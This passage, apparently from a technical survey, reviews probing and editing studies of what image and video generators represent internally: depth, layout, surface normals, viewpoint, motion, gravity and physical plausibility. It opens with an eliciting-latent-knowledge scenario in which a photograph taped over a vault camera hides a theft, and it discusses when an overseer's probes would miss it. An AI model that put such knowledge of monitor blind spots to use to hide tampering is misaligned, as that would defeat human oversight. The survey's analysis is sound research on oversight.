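A past includes the earlier actions and footage, so two pasts can differ even if their footage is identical. Suppose a plan involves taping a photograph of the diamond over the vault's camera without visibly changing the footage. Three different pasts could then have the same footage: nobody has tampered with anything, the photograph is up and the diamond is still behind it, or the photograph is up and the diamond is gone. What the vault can do next determines which of these pasts a predictor must tell apart.

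| What the vault can do later | What the footage would then show | Pasts the best predictor must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Only wait | A diamond in all three cases | None |
| Move a robot arm past the pedestal | The arm, but only if there is no photograph | Tampering from no tampering |
| Move the arm and also uncover the lens | The diamond or an empty pedestal | All three |

In the middle row, the predictor can improve its predictions by representing the photograph, but still not by representing the theft. An overseer might find a clear internal signal for tampering and none for the missing diamond.

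A better fake than a photograph could remove even the signal of tampering. To look genuine forever, whatever actions follow, the false feed would have to respond as a real camera does, for instance by drawing the robot arm in front of a diamond that is no longer there. This would be hard to achieve, but Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, which allows it. They argue that the hack must affect the predictor's computation, which may be true while the predictor works out what the plan does to the camera. But once it has established that the footage will look normal from then on, it can predict accurately without keeping track of the diamond.

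If a later action would expose the theft, representing the theft does improve prediction, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose that half of the tampered cases involve a theft and that the vault uncovers the lens in one training sequence out of a thousand. Tracking the diamond then lowers the predictor's log loss by one bit in that sequence, or a thousandth of a bit per sequence on average. Training could easily fail to produce such a small improvement while larger errors remain.

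Allowing more inputs can only split causal states, because each new input adds a condition that two pasts must meet to count as equivalent. Eslami and colleagues' query network, which had to predict the view from any camera position, fits this pattern. Brodjian and colleagues obtained a similar effect in a small simulated world of moving discs, where withholding the next viewpoint made the discs' positions easier to edit in the activations. At most, a causal state captures the simulator's own state or, where the past leaves that uncertain, the probabilities of the possible states. Enlarging the network doesn't change the causal states. Brodjian and colleagues point out that if a small model already predicts nearly perfectly, increasing its size adds no incentive to represent distinctions that the causal state leaves out.

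The argument concerns what a perfect predictor must represent, and a real network can represent more or less than that. It might still track the diamond after a photograph covers the lens, because a single method for tracking objects works well in thousands of ordinary scenes and nothing switches it off in this one. The causal state therefore can't prove that a particular predictor has lost the diamond. It does show that accurate footage alone doesn't guarantee that the predictor represents the diamond, and it identifies the cases in which a readout is most likely to fail.

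### Footage in place of a state

Most video generators, as Wang and colleagues point out, use past frames in place of a separate state. In such "stateless" models, the prediction of the next frame, O(t+1), becomes

O(t+1) ~ P(O(t+1) | O(1), …, O(t), A(t))

The model generates the next frame from the earlier frames and the current action A(t), adds the new frame to the history and repeats. Only this history passes from one step to the next. If memory limits the history to the last few seconds, the model's input contains no information about a theft that happened earlier and left no trace in the recent frames.

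Generators that refine a whole clip at once don't go through time in order, so they never reach a point where they have processed the present but not the future. Wang and colleagues add that text prompts make such models harder to interpret. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall because of the prompt rather than because of anything the model represents about gravity.

However, this describes what the designers built in, and a network can still recompute a scene state from the stored frames each time it runs. Language models trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello are not given the board, but Brodjian and colleagues find that such a model builds a representation of it in its middle layers and predicts from that. Their model of moving discs seems to predict more directly, by shifting the recent frames along and refining the result into the next frame. Both networks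 have the same architecture, so an overseer cannot tell from the architecture which method to expect. Without a separate state, an overseer has no fixed variable to monitor and may have to locate a fact again at each step.

### Errors in the picture

Some critics argue instead from the output, reasoning that a generator that computed its pictures from an accurate scene would not draw impossible shadows. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) looked in generated images for violations of projective geometry, the rules for how a three-dimensional scene appears on a flat picture. In a photograph of a straight road, for example, the two edges converge on one vanishing point, and under a single lamp all shadows point away from it.

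Sarkar and colleagues generated images from captions of real photographs, then trained three classifiers to tell the generated images from the photographs using geometric features rather than pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used the straight lines in the image, and the third used a map of how each point is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points. To exclude giveaways in colour or texture, the researchers also tested the classifiers on images that an ordinary pixel-based classifier could not tell apart better than chance. On those, the best geometric classifiers reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84. Although the generated images used in training came from one generator, Kandinsky 3, the classifiers also worked on images from several others, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

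A good AUC shows that the geometry of generated images differs from that of real ones, but not necessarily that it is wrong. Generated rooms might just have fewer long lines or more shadows. Sarkar and colleagues found that such overall differences help identify generated images, though less than the full classifiers do. Maps of what the classifiers relied on also often highlight shadows that point in conflicting directions. The researchers suspect that correct geometry requires tighter coordination across the image than generators of the time could achieve.

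*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that generative models can learn to produce expert-like output without the understanding a person would need to produce it. It compared models with people at generating text and images, and then at choosing the right answer from several options or answering questions about generated content. The models often matched or beat people at generating but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. For images, though, one network drew the picture and another answered the questions, so the results are weak evidence of what the image generator represented. For text, the same network did both, but its wrong answers are also weak evidence, because a model can represent a fact internally and still give a different answer, which is why eliciting latent knowledge is difficult.

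Both studies tested models that are now long outdated, so neither shows how often current generators make such mistakes. According to Brodjian and colleagues, Bingyi Kang and others found in 2025 that video generators predict motion accurately in situations like those they trained on and poorly in unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the models learned something narrower than general laws of motion, and it is what one would expect from the "local" world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe.

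Visible errors are therefore evidence against a complete and accurate world model that controls the whole picture, but the generator may still have a partial one. Sarkar and colleagues cite studies that had found information about depth and surface orientation inside image generators, and conclude that the generators cannot fully turn this information into correct pictures. A network might represent the direction of the light to within 20 degrees, which is accurate enough for a probe to detect but not for drawing consistent shadows. Or it might represent the direction exactly in one layer and lose it in a later one. The picture looks wrong in either case, so finding out which has happened requires examining the activations.

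## Reading depth and layout from image generators

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, learned from captioned pictures without depth measurements. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined whether its first version still represents, while generating a picture, which part is the main object and how near each surface is to the viewer.

### Fitting the probes

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images from different prompts and starting noise, using 15 denoising steps for each. They discarded images that had sexual or violent content, visibly corrupted objects, or no depth (as in black-and-white comic art). They also discarded images in which their labelling program found no main object. This left 617 images, 246 for fitting the probes and 371 for testing them.

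Nobody can measure the true depths in a generated picture, because there is no real scene behind it. The labels instead came from running two existing vision models on the finished images. TRACER marks the pixels of the object that stands out most. MiDaS gives every pixel a relative depth value, which is higher for nearer surfaces.

The probes read Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers. Each layer divides the image into a grid of between 8 by 8 and 64 by 64 cells and computes 320 to 1,280 activations per cell. The depth probe takes a weighted sum of each cell's activations, using the same weights in every cell. Enlarging the resulting grid to 512 by 512 gives the depth map. The object probe works the same way but produces two scores per cell, one for "object" and one for "background". Neither probe can combine evidence from different parts of the picture, so the network must have done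 that already. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate depth probe and object probe for each combination of 16 layers and 15 steps.

They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels that the probe marks as the object, and B is the set that TRACER marks. If each contains 1,000 pixels and they share 850, the Dice coefficient is 1,700 / 2,000 = 0.85. The coefficient ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. A probe that marks nothing scores 0, even if the object is so small that plain accuracy would be high. For depth, Chen and colleagues used the root mean squared error against the MiDaS map, measured in relative units rather than metres.

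| What the probe reads | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised diffusion model, step 15, best result | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The randomised model has the same layers as Stable Diffusion but random weights. It shows how well a probe can do just by having many activations to choose from. Probes did far better on the trained model, so training must have put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

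The autoencoder rows help show whether the diffusion model built this information or received it in the compressed latent. The autoencoder's attention layer revealed the main object fairly well once the latent was clean, but never much about depth. The diffusion model therefore seems to compute depth itself, at least in this simple linear form.

The network's convolutional layers gave weaker readings, which improved only where the network had shrunk the image so far that a small filter covered much of it. This makes sense if depth depends on the whole picture, which a network that assembles patches locally never uses.

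Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. In one example, the probe found the layout of a hotel room at step 5, whereas MiDaS failed on the decoded image until step 11. This comparison overstates the probe's lead because MiDaS received a picture decoded from the partly noisy latent rather than the clean estimate at the same step, which would have been easier to interpret.

### Moving an object by changing activations

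To test whether Stable Diffusion uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move objects by editing that information. For each test image, they shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically, in five random ways. They then generated the image again from the same prompt and noise, but changed the network's activations during the first five steps. Keeping the probe's weights fixed, they adjusted the activations of the attention layers in the second half of the network until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. The network continued from the altered activations, and they used TRACER to mark the main object in the new image.

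The median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. It was 0.46 without the edit, because a shift of this size leaves a large object partly overlapping its old position. The edit had mostly moved the objects as intended, though not precisely. Chen and colleagues also shifted whole depth maps, this time by changing all the attention layers in the first three steps. The median depth error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

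In some edits made by hand, copying an object's depth values to another place in the map made a second object appear there. Increasing the second object's distance and shrinking it in the map to match made it look farther away, and in some pictures it became blurred like a distant background. Edits late in the generation process could not move objects effectively.

Position and depth in Stable Diffusion can therefore be edited as well as decoded. The baseline was an unedited picture, so the comparison doesn't show what an equally large but unrelated change to the activations would do. Still, an arbitrary change would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place.

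The experiment has other limits that matter more to an overseer. MiDaS's depth labels contain mistakes, and a probe that reproduces them scores better than one that gives the true depth. The images were generated by Stable Diffusion, and the corrupted ones were left out, so the scores don't show how well the probes work when generation goes wrong. Most importantly, the labels describe only what is visible in the finished picture, so a probe trained on them would treat a taped photograph of a diamond as a real diamond.

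### Shadows, support and surface orientation

Labelled photographs avoid the first two of these problems. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used several existing datasets of photographs for which people had marked objects, shadows and materials, or sensors had recorded depth. They compressed each photograph, added some noise, ran it through Stable Diffusion and averaged the activations over each marked region. They then used a linear probe to answer a yes-or-no question about two regions from the difference between their averages. For each question, they used the layer and noise level that worked best on separate validation images.

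For comparison, they probed several other networks, including DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images but doesn't generate any, and VQGAN, an older image generator. The scores are AUCs on test images.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they on the same plane? | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.813 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
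| Are they made of the same material? | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.655 |
| Does B support A? | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.841 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.918 |

Stable Diffusion's activations contain a good deal of information about real scenes, but DINOv2's contain about as much. This counts against the idea that a network acquires such information because it has to generate scenes, since learning to recognise what different images have in common seems to work equally well.

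Some of these questions are also easier than they sound. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, so a probe could often match the two by position, without information about the light. The high score is thus compatible with the conflicting shadows that Sarkar and colleagues found in generated images.

The depth question left out pairs in which the farther region was less than 1.2 times as far away as the nearer one. OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, reached 0.992 on it. But *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested a smaller network of the same type on the depth of every pixel in indoor photographs, and only 52% of its predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Networks of this type produced blurry depth maps that seemed to follow rough rules, such as that the floor is close. Stable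 Diffusion reached 83% on the same test and DINOv2 93%. The probe was nonlinear and drew on several layers, so it may have worked out some of the depth itself instead of reading it from the network, but all the networks had the same advantage.

A different way to get information out of a generator is to make it draw the answer. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, did this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to a layer. If the layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the new output is

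o = Wa + UVa

where U and V are narrow matrices with few entries. Training changes only U and V. In Stable Diffusion these extra weights amounted to 0.17% of the total. The adapted network takes a photograph and, in a single pass, outputs a map of surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. With other sets of extra weights it outputs depth, albedo (a surface's own colour) or shading.

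Du and colleagues trained the extra weights on labels from existing vision models, then tested them on photographs with measured surface normals. With 4,000 training images, the mean error was 20.3 degrees, close to the 18.9 degrees of the model that supplied the labels. A linear probe had an error of 28.5 degrees, and training it on 16,000 images barely helped, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. Du and colleagues conclude that the information is spread through the network and that a probe of a single layer misses much of it.

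The extra weights might have learned to calculate normals themselves. To test this, Du and colleagues applied the same training to a randomised network, and it failed. Later versions of Stable Diffusion, which generate better images, also gave better normals. These results rule out the extra weights doing everything alone, but they don't prove that normals were already there. A trained network also contains edges, textures and object parts, and a small addition could learn to compute normals from these. El Banani and colleagues left the networks' weights unchanged for this reason, because a good result after changing them might only mean that the original weights were a good starting point.

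StyleGAN, an older type of generator, gives somewhat cleaner evidence. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) reports easily accessible internal representations of normals, depth, albedo and shading, although the model was never trained on maps of these properties. The recovered maps stayed stable when the lighting changed, which suggests that the generator separates surfaces from light. At the time, the method worked only on generated images, not photographs.

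### Matching a point across viewpoints

Estimating depth in a single picture is a weak test of three-dimensional knowledge. A network can do it from cues such as size, blur and height in the picture, and the estimate holds only for that camera position. If the camera moves to the other side of a mug, the handle's depth and outline change, and the handle may move from the left of the picture to the right. To recognise it as the same handle, a network needs a representation that stays the same across both views. It could estimate depth perfectly in both pictures without having such a representation.

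El Banani and colleagues tested for such a connection without fitting a probe. They passed two photographs of the same object separately through a network and matched each point in one photograph to the point in the other with the most similar activations. They kept the 1,000 clearest matches and counted how many were close to the correct point on the object's surface.

| Angle between the two views | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 |
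|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 25.7% | 45.9% |
| 90 to 120 degrees | 11.1% | 32.0% |

Every network got worse as the angle between the views grew, as expected when less of the surface is visible in both pictures. But Stable Diffusion fell from among the best to among the worst. In indoor scenes, its share of correct matches dropped from 66% for views less than 15 degrees apart to 8% for views more than 60 degrees apart. No other network did well at the larger angles either.

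On chairs, the model usually matched a leg with a leg and a seat corner with a seat corner, but often the wrong one. From these mistakes, El Banani and colleagues conclude that the activations combine the type of part with its position in the picture. They suspect a link to a known fault in which 3D objects made with image generators sometimes have several faces.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a single 3D description that stays the same from every angle. The comparison uses all the activations at a point, so those that depend on the viewpoint could mask a smaller set that doesn't. Good matching also doesn't guarantee that a model represents 3D structure. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), DINOv2 matched points across views very well, but probes recovered the 3D properties of the whole scene poorly from its activations. DINOv2 may recognise a chair's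 leg from many angles without representing where the leg is.

### Newer image generators

More recent work supports the findings on layout and surface orientation. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that after about 20% of the denoising steps, activations already show where objects will be in the finished image and can help predict its quality.

Newer generators predict surface normals accurately after adaptation. *Edit2Perceive* (2025) trained FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, and a version of it made for editing images. Their mean errors on a standard set of indoor photographs were 16.4 and 15.7 degrees. *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior* (2026) applied LoRA to the newer FLUX 3 Image Klein and reached 17.5 degrees on photographs from the same collection, or 15.8 when it also adapted the autoencoder. Neither result shows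 how much of the accuracy came from the extra training.

*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) largely removes that doubt by giving image editors a photograph and a written request for a normal map, with no training for the task. FireRed-Image-Edit had a mean error of 17.7 degrees and Qwen-Image-Edit 20.5. LongCat-Image-Edit had an error of 67.9 degrees, but it often drew a stylised picture instead of a normal map, so its error is weak evidence about what it represents. The other two results show that an image editor can work out surface orientation, but not that it does so when asked for an ordinary picture.

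Changes in viewpoint are still harder to handle than changes in lighting. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) used FLUX activations to align pairs of photographs. When the lighting differed, the alignment was accurate to within one pixel for 62.5% of pairs. When the camera had moved, this fell to 22.0%, below the 26.8% of SIFT, a much older hand-designed method.

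Training on several views seems to help. *Repurposing Geometric Foundation Models for Multi-view Diffusion* (2026) studied diffusion models that generate new views of a scene from given ones. Attention linked matching points across views in the part of the network that produces the new views, but there were almost no such links in the part that processes the given ones. The generative query network also had to draw a scene from a second position, but these diffusion models can compare the views directly.

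In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested whether activations reveal the direction from which a camera sees two objects, a property between depth and full agreement across views. In the main experiment, the objects were a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moved around them, the renderer adjusted the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of the spheres at exactly the same pixels, so a probe couldn't get the direction from their positions. Sizes, shading and shadows still changed, so Ding also trained a small network on measurements of these visible features alone.

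For camera positions like those in the training set, the measurements worked as well as the activations, with errors of a few degrees for both. For positions well outside that range, the network that used measurements was off by 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. Linear probes of PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were off by 6 to 9 degrees, and a probe of Stable Diffusion 3 by 22. A probe fitted to the models' input was much worse than one fitted to later layers. These generators therefore compute more about viewing direction than the measured sizes and shadows capture. Networks that don't generate images, including DINOv2, do too.

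Ding also found that the generators store the direction in a similar way from scene to scene. Let α be the viewing direction, and h the difference between the activations at the two spheres, after subtracting its average over a camera path. Then

h ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

with the same matrix W for every scene. In PixArt-α this explained 71% of the variation in unseen scenes, and the two directions in W changed little when Ding varied the lighting or the floor. But it broke down for scanned household objects. Each pair then needed its own W, and the diffusion transformers' probes failed outside the range of the training cameras. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better there, so the newer architecture was not an improvement in this respect.

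Editing the viewing direction gave a different result from Chen and colleagues' edits to layout. When Ding removed the viewing direction from the activations at one layer of PixArt-α, the error of a probe at the next layer rose from 7 to 37 degrees, which shows that later layers get much of this information from the edited layer. But setting the direction 90 or 180 degrees away turned the generated view by at most 7 degrees, and instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. Ding's explanation is that the viewpoint also depends on evidence in the floor, shadows and background, which an edit at the spheres does not reach, whereas Chen and colleagues had changed activations across the whole picture.

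## Reading motion, gravity and 3D structure from video generators

A single picture can show where a ball is, but not how fast it is moving or how strongly gravity pulls on it. Those facts can be inferred only from several frames, so a video generator that represents them must have combined evidence across time. Researchers have recently found such facts in the activations of several generators. They have also found 3D structure that stays consistent across camera positions, for which the evidence from image generators was weak.

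### Getting activations for a labelled clip

A simulator can supply clips with exact speeds for fitting a probe, but a diffusion model normally generates its own clips, which have no recorded speeds.

Kneifl and colleagues get around this by giving the network z, a noisy version of a compressed simulated clip, x. The network was trained on inputs made the same way, so z is a typical input. But when the noise is heavy, many different clips could have produced z, and the activations contain only what the network can infer from the little information about x that remains.

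The experiments in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* run the sampler backwards instead. Normal generation moves z a small step Δ at a time along the predicted velocity v. The researchers start from the clean compressed clip, at t = 1, and subtract these steps until they reach noise at t = 0:

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ·v(z(t), t)

After 100 steps the clip has become a pattern of noise from which the model would regenerate it with only minor flaws. The intermediate states look noisy, but they still determine almost everything in the clip, including any impossible event. With added noise, a good probe score at a high noise level means the network has recovered a fact from faint evidence, but with a reversed sampler the fact was still in the input, in a form that is hard to read.

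An overseer would usually want to probe a video as the model first generates it, before any labels exist for it, so the probe has to be trained on other clips. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tried this with about 4,500 clips that came from seven text-to-video generators and that people had rated for physical plausibility. They added noise to the clips, passed them through CogVideoX-2B and trained a small network to predict the ratings from the activations. To use the network during generation, they started four videos from different noise, scored them at two intermediate steps, and dropped the lower-scoring half each time. The surviving video was as physically consistent as one chosen from four finished videos, and took 37% less time to produce.

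Early scores were thus about as useful as late ones, but neither was very accurate. The best linear probe had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a probe of the noised latent at the same noise level. The activations also differed strongly between clips from different generators. When Tang and colleagues fitted a probe to one generator's clips and tested it on another's, the AUC averaged 0.54, close to guessing. A probe for plausibility may therefore partly detect the style of a particular generator.

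### Speed, gravity and launch angle

Simulated clips need no human ratings and don't differ in style. Kneifl and colleagues rendered 200 clips of each of three scenarios: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying through the air under gravity that varied from clip to clip. They also varied the balls' sizes, colours and starting conditions. They made each ball's mass depend on its size, because otherwise nothing in the video would have revealed the mass.

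The experiment used the largest open image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. Each model received the clean first frame, an empty prompt and the noised clip. For comparison, the same kind of linear probe was fitted to each model's input (the noised latent and the first frame), averaged over the same area around the ball. The table gives R² on unseen clips when signal and noise are equally strong, with the score for the input probe in brackets.

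| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

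At the highest noise level, the noise had about 10,000 times the power of the signal, and a probe of the input did no better than chance on any quantity. Yet probes of Wan's and CogVideoX's activations could read the rolling ball's speed and direction precisely. For Open-Sora, this required a much cleaner input.

As the noise decreased, probes on the input came to predict speed and direction about as well as probes on the activations did, but not gravity or launch angle. Even at the lowest noise level, the R² for gravity and launch angle was 0.40 to 0.69 higher from the activations than from the input in every model. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the labels between clips, the probes' average R² fell to −0.056, so the high scores don't come merely from having many activations to fit.

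The network can't add information about a clip that isn't in its input. Anyone with the clean clip could track the ball and calculate gravity from its path. The gap shows that the network does something equivalent and represents the result so that a weighted sum can extract it. The gap probably overstates the network's contribution, though, because averaging the latent around the ball discards most of the path. A probe that kept the ball's position in each frame might recover gravity from the input fairly well.

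### Where the information is

The best scores came from the 1 to 2% of tokens on and just around the ball. In Wan, predicting gravity from these tokens gave an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.13 from the average of all tokens. Areas of the same size elsewhere in the picture did much worse, even one that followed a mirror image of the ball's path.

The information is also concentrated in time. Gravity affects the ball's acceleration, which a single video frame can't reveal. The compressed latent for a single moment, which covers four or eight video frames, gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, even without noise. The activations at the ball for the same moment gave 0.41 to 0.81, so attention must have brought in information from the rest of the clip.

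In the collision clips, a probe of the activations from before the impact could partly predict the speeds after it. It scored 80% as high as a probe of the later activations in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. These models process the whole clip at once, including the frames after the impact, so the result doesn't show that they predicted the outcome in advance.

An overseer could save a lot of work by probing only the tokens around an object. To find those tokens, Kneifl and colleagues used the ball's position from the simulator, but in real footage an overseer would have to track the object. If a photograph covers the camera in the SmartVault, the diamond has no visible position to track, and these experiments don't show which tokens would then encode facts about it.

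### New scenes and edited motion

Kneifl and colleagues changed the scenes to test whether the probes depended on details of the originals. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, the overhead view with a side view, and two colliding balls with five. The probes often failed when used unchanged, with a negative R² in 26 of 57 tests.

But the predictions still mostly rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90. The errors were largely in scale and offset, as if the probe were using the wrong units. The researchers therefore kept the probe's weights w and corrected only its output:

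prediction = a·(w·h) + b

Here h is the list of activations, and a and b are two numbers fitted to ten labelled clips of the new scene. After this correction, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes. Open-Sora's probes had done well on most quantities in the original scenes, but their median R² fell from 0.84 to 0.30. The change of camera was the hardest for Wan and CogVideoX.

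This limits what an overseer could learn in an unfamiliar situation. Without labelled examples from the new scene, a probe might still identify the faster of two objects, but its estimate of either speed could be far off. Kneifl and colleagues also changed only one thing at a time, whereas a plan that people don't understand could change many at once.

They then tested whether changing the activations changes the motion. They picked 52 patterns of starting noise from which each model generated a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they pushed the activations of one block towards the values that a probe associated with rolling right.

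| Share of 52 clips | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after a push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right after a prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball rolls right after a push to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still clearly rolls left after a push to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The direction of rolling can therefore be edited in all three models, though unreliably. The pushes also did damage. In the bottom row, a push to the left should have changed nothing, but the tracking program could no longer identify a clear leftward motion in half of CogVideoX's clips and two thirds of Open-Sora's.

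Probes can decode gravity and speed, but nobody has shown that either can be edited in these models. Editing direction required a separate push for each token. The probes that work best for other quantities use an average over tokens, and when Kneifl and colleagues applied one averaged push to every token, the video deteriorated before the ball changed course. Their probes also extract single quantities such as speed, without testing whether those quantities follow a common law. Separate experiments with pendulums examine that question.

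### Possible and impossible events

A signal that something impossible has happened might be more useful to an overseer. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* tests for this with two sets of clips, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair ordinary events with impossible ones. For example, an object goes behind a screen and is missing when the screen drops, or it comes out with a different shape. Recognising many of these events requires keeping track of an object while it is out of sight.

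The researchers ran the sampler in reverse on each clip, averaged the activations over all tokens and fitted linear probes to tell possible clips from impossible ones. They also probed video encoders, which turn a video into activations but don't generate videos. V-JEPA 2 is an encoder trained to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a video.

Halfway along the reversed path, probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan were right on 81.27% of unseen clips, averaged over its blocks. Probes on V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L) reached 71.36%, and those on the compressed latent reached 50%, the same as guessing. CogVideoX and LTX-Video also beat the encoders. Later experiments have challenged both the 50% baseline and the paper's claim that generators encode more than their videos show.

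On IntPhys 2, a harder set with realistic scenes and moving cameras, every generator and encoder scored only about 55% to 68%, and the generators had no overall advantage. The generators did better on clips with simple motion. From videos of a ball flying in an arc, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the two other generators.

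The advantage over encoders also depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared LTX-Video with several encoders on Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that includes clips from IntPhys and InfLevel. They kept both clips of a pair in the same data split, so no probe was trained on one and tested on the other. A pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both clips correctly, which happens 25% of the time by guessing.

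With a linear probe, LTX-Video got 50.2% of pairs right and the best encoder 47.9%. With a probe that used attention to combine tokens, an encoder from the V-JEPA family reached 95.0% and LTX-Video 83.0%. On IntPhys 2, the attention probe favoured encoders even more, with 73.9% for the best one and 48.4% for LTX-Video, where guessing gives about 17%. A network can therefore learn to distinguish possible from impossible events without generating anything. A linear probe's accuracy depends on how accessible a network's information is as well as how much it has, so Wan's lead over V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that generation teaches more physics.

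How the activations are obtained matters here too. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, reversing the sampler in 20 steps instead of 100 cut Wan's accuracy from 82% to 57%, although the model could still rebuild the videos well. The paper concludes that the physical signal depends on following the model's exact path between clip and noise, and that random noise takes the input off this path.

Kneifl and colleagues' results don't fit that conclusion as a general claim, since they decoded speed and gravity very accurately from randomly noised clips. This is possibly because speed affects every frame, whereas an impossible event may be visible for only a moment, which added noise can easily hide. A coarse reversal may also produce inputs that match neither the model's training data nor its normal path, in which case the low accuracy would partly reflect the unusual inputs.

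### Easiest to read, most important to change

The probes read plausibility best in the middle or later part of each network, at block 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. To find which blocks mattered most for the output, the researchers regenerated videos of 180 possible events while adding random noise to the activations of one block. They then ran each new video backwards through the sampler and measured how far the probes' scores had moved towards "impossible".

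In Wan, the damage had the largest effect in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, and LTX-Video was most sensitive in both its early and late ones. A probe therefore reads plausibility best from different blocks than those where damage reduces it most. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and that later blocks put it in a form that a linear probe can use.

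A simpler explanation is that every later block builds on the early ones, so damage to the early ones spreads further. The noise also disturbed everything in a block, not only the plausibility signal. And the experiment measured damage with a probe, which a blurry or distorted video might also affect. The experiment is good evidence that an overseer can't choose where to edit by looking for the most accurate probe, but much weaker evidence that the generator uses the plausibility signal.

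### No shared physics engine in video encoders

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined in more detail how encoders store motion, using V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, a probe's accuracy at judging physical plausibility on IntPhys rose sharply from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Speed was decodable from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion was decodable only from the depth where plausibility was too.

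A physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move, typically stores each object's velocity once and uses it for every purpose. If an encoder worked this way, it might use the same stored direction of motion to judge plausibility. Joseph and colleagues therefore compared the set of activation patterns that carries information about motion with the set that carries information about plausibility. The average angles between the two sets were 69 to 83 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap, and the overlap was no larger than expected by chance.

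The encoders also spread direction over 40 to 50 independent patterns. When the researchers changed only one pattern to set a new direction, a probe decoded a direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing all the patterns brought the error below half a degree. The researchers conclude that the encoders use separate, distributed representations for different tasks instead of one compact physical state.

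The two tasks did rely on some of the same computation. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby moments at the depth where direction appeared, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, and the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.83. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

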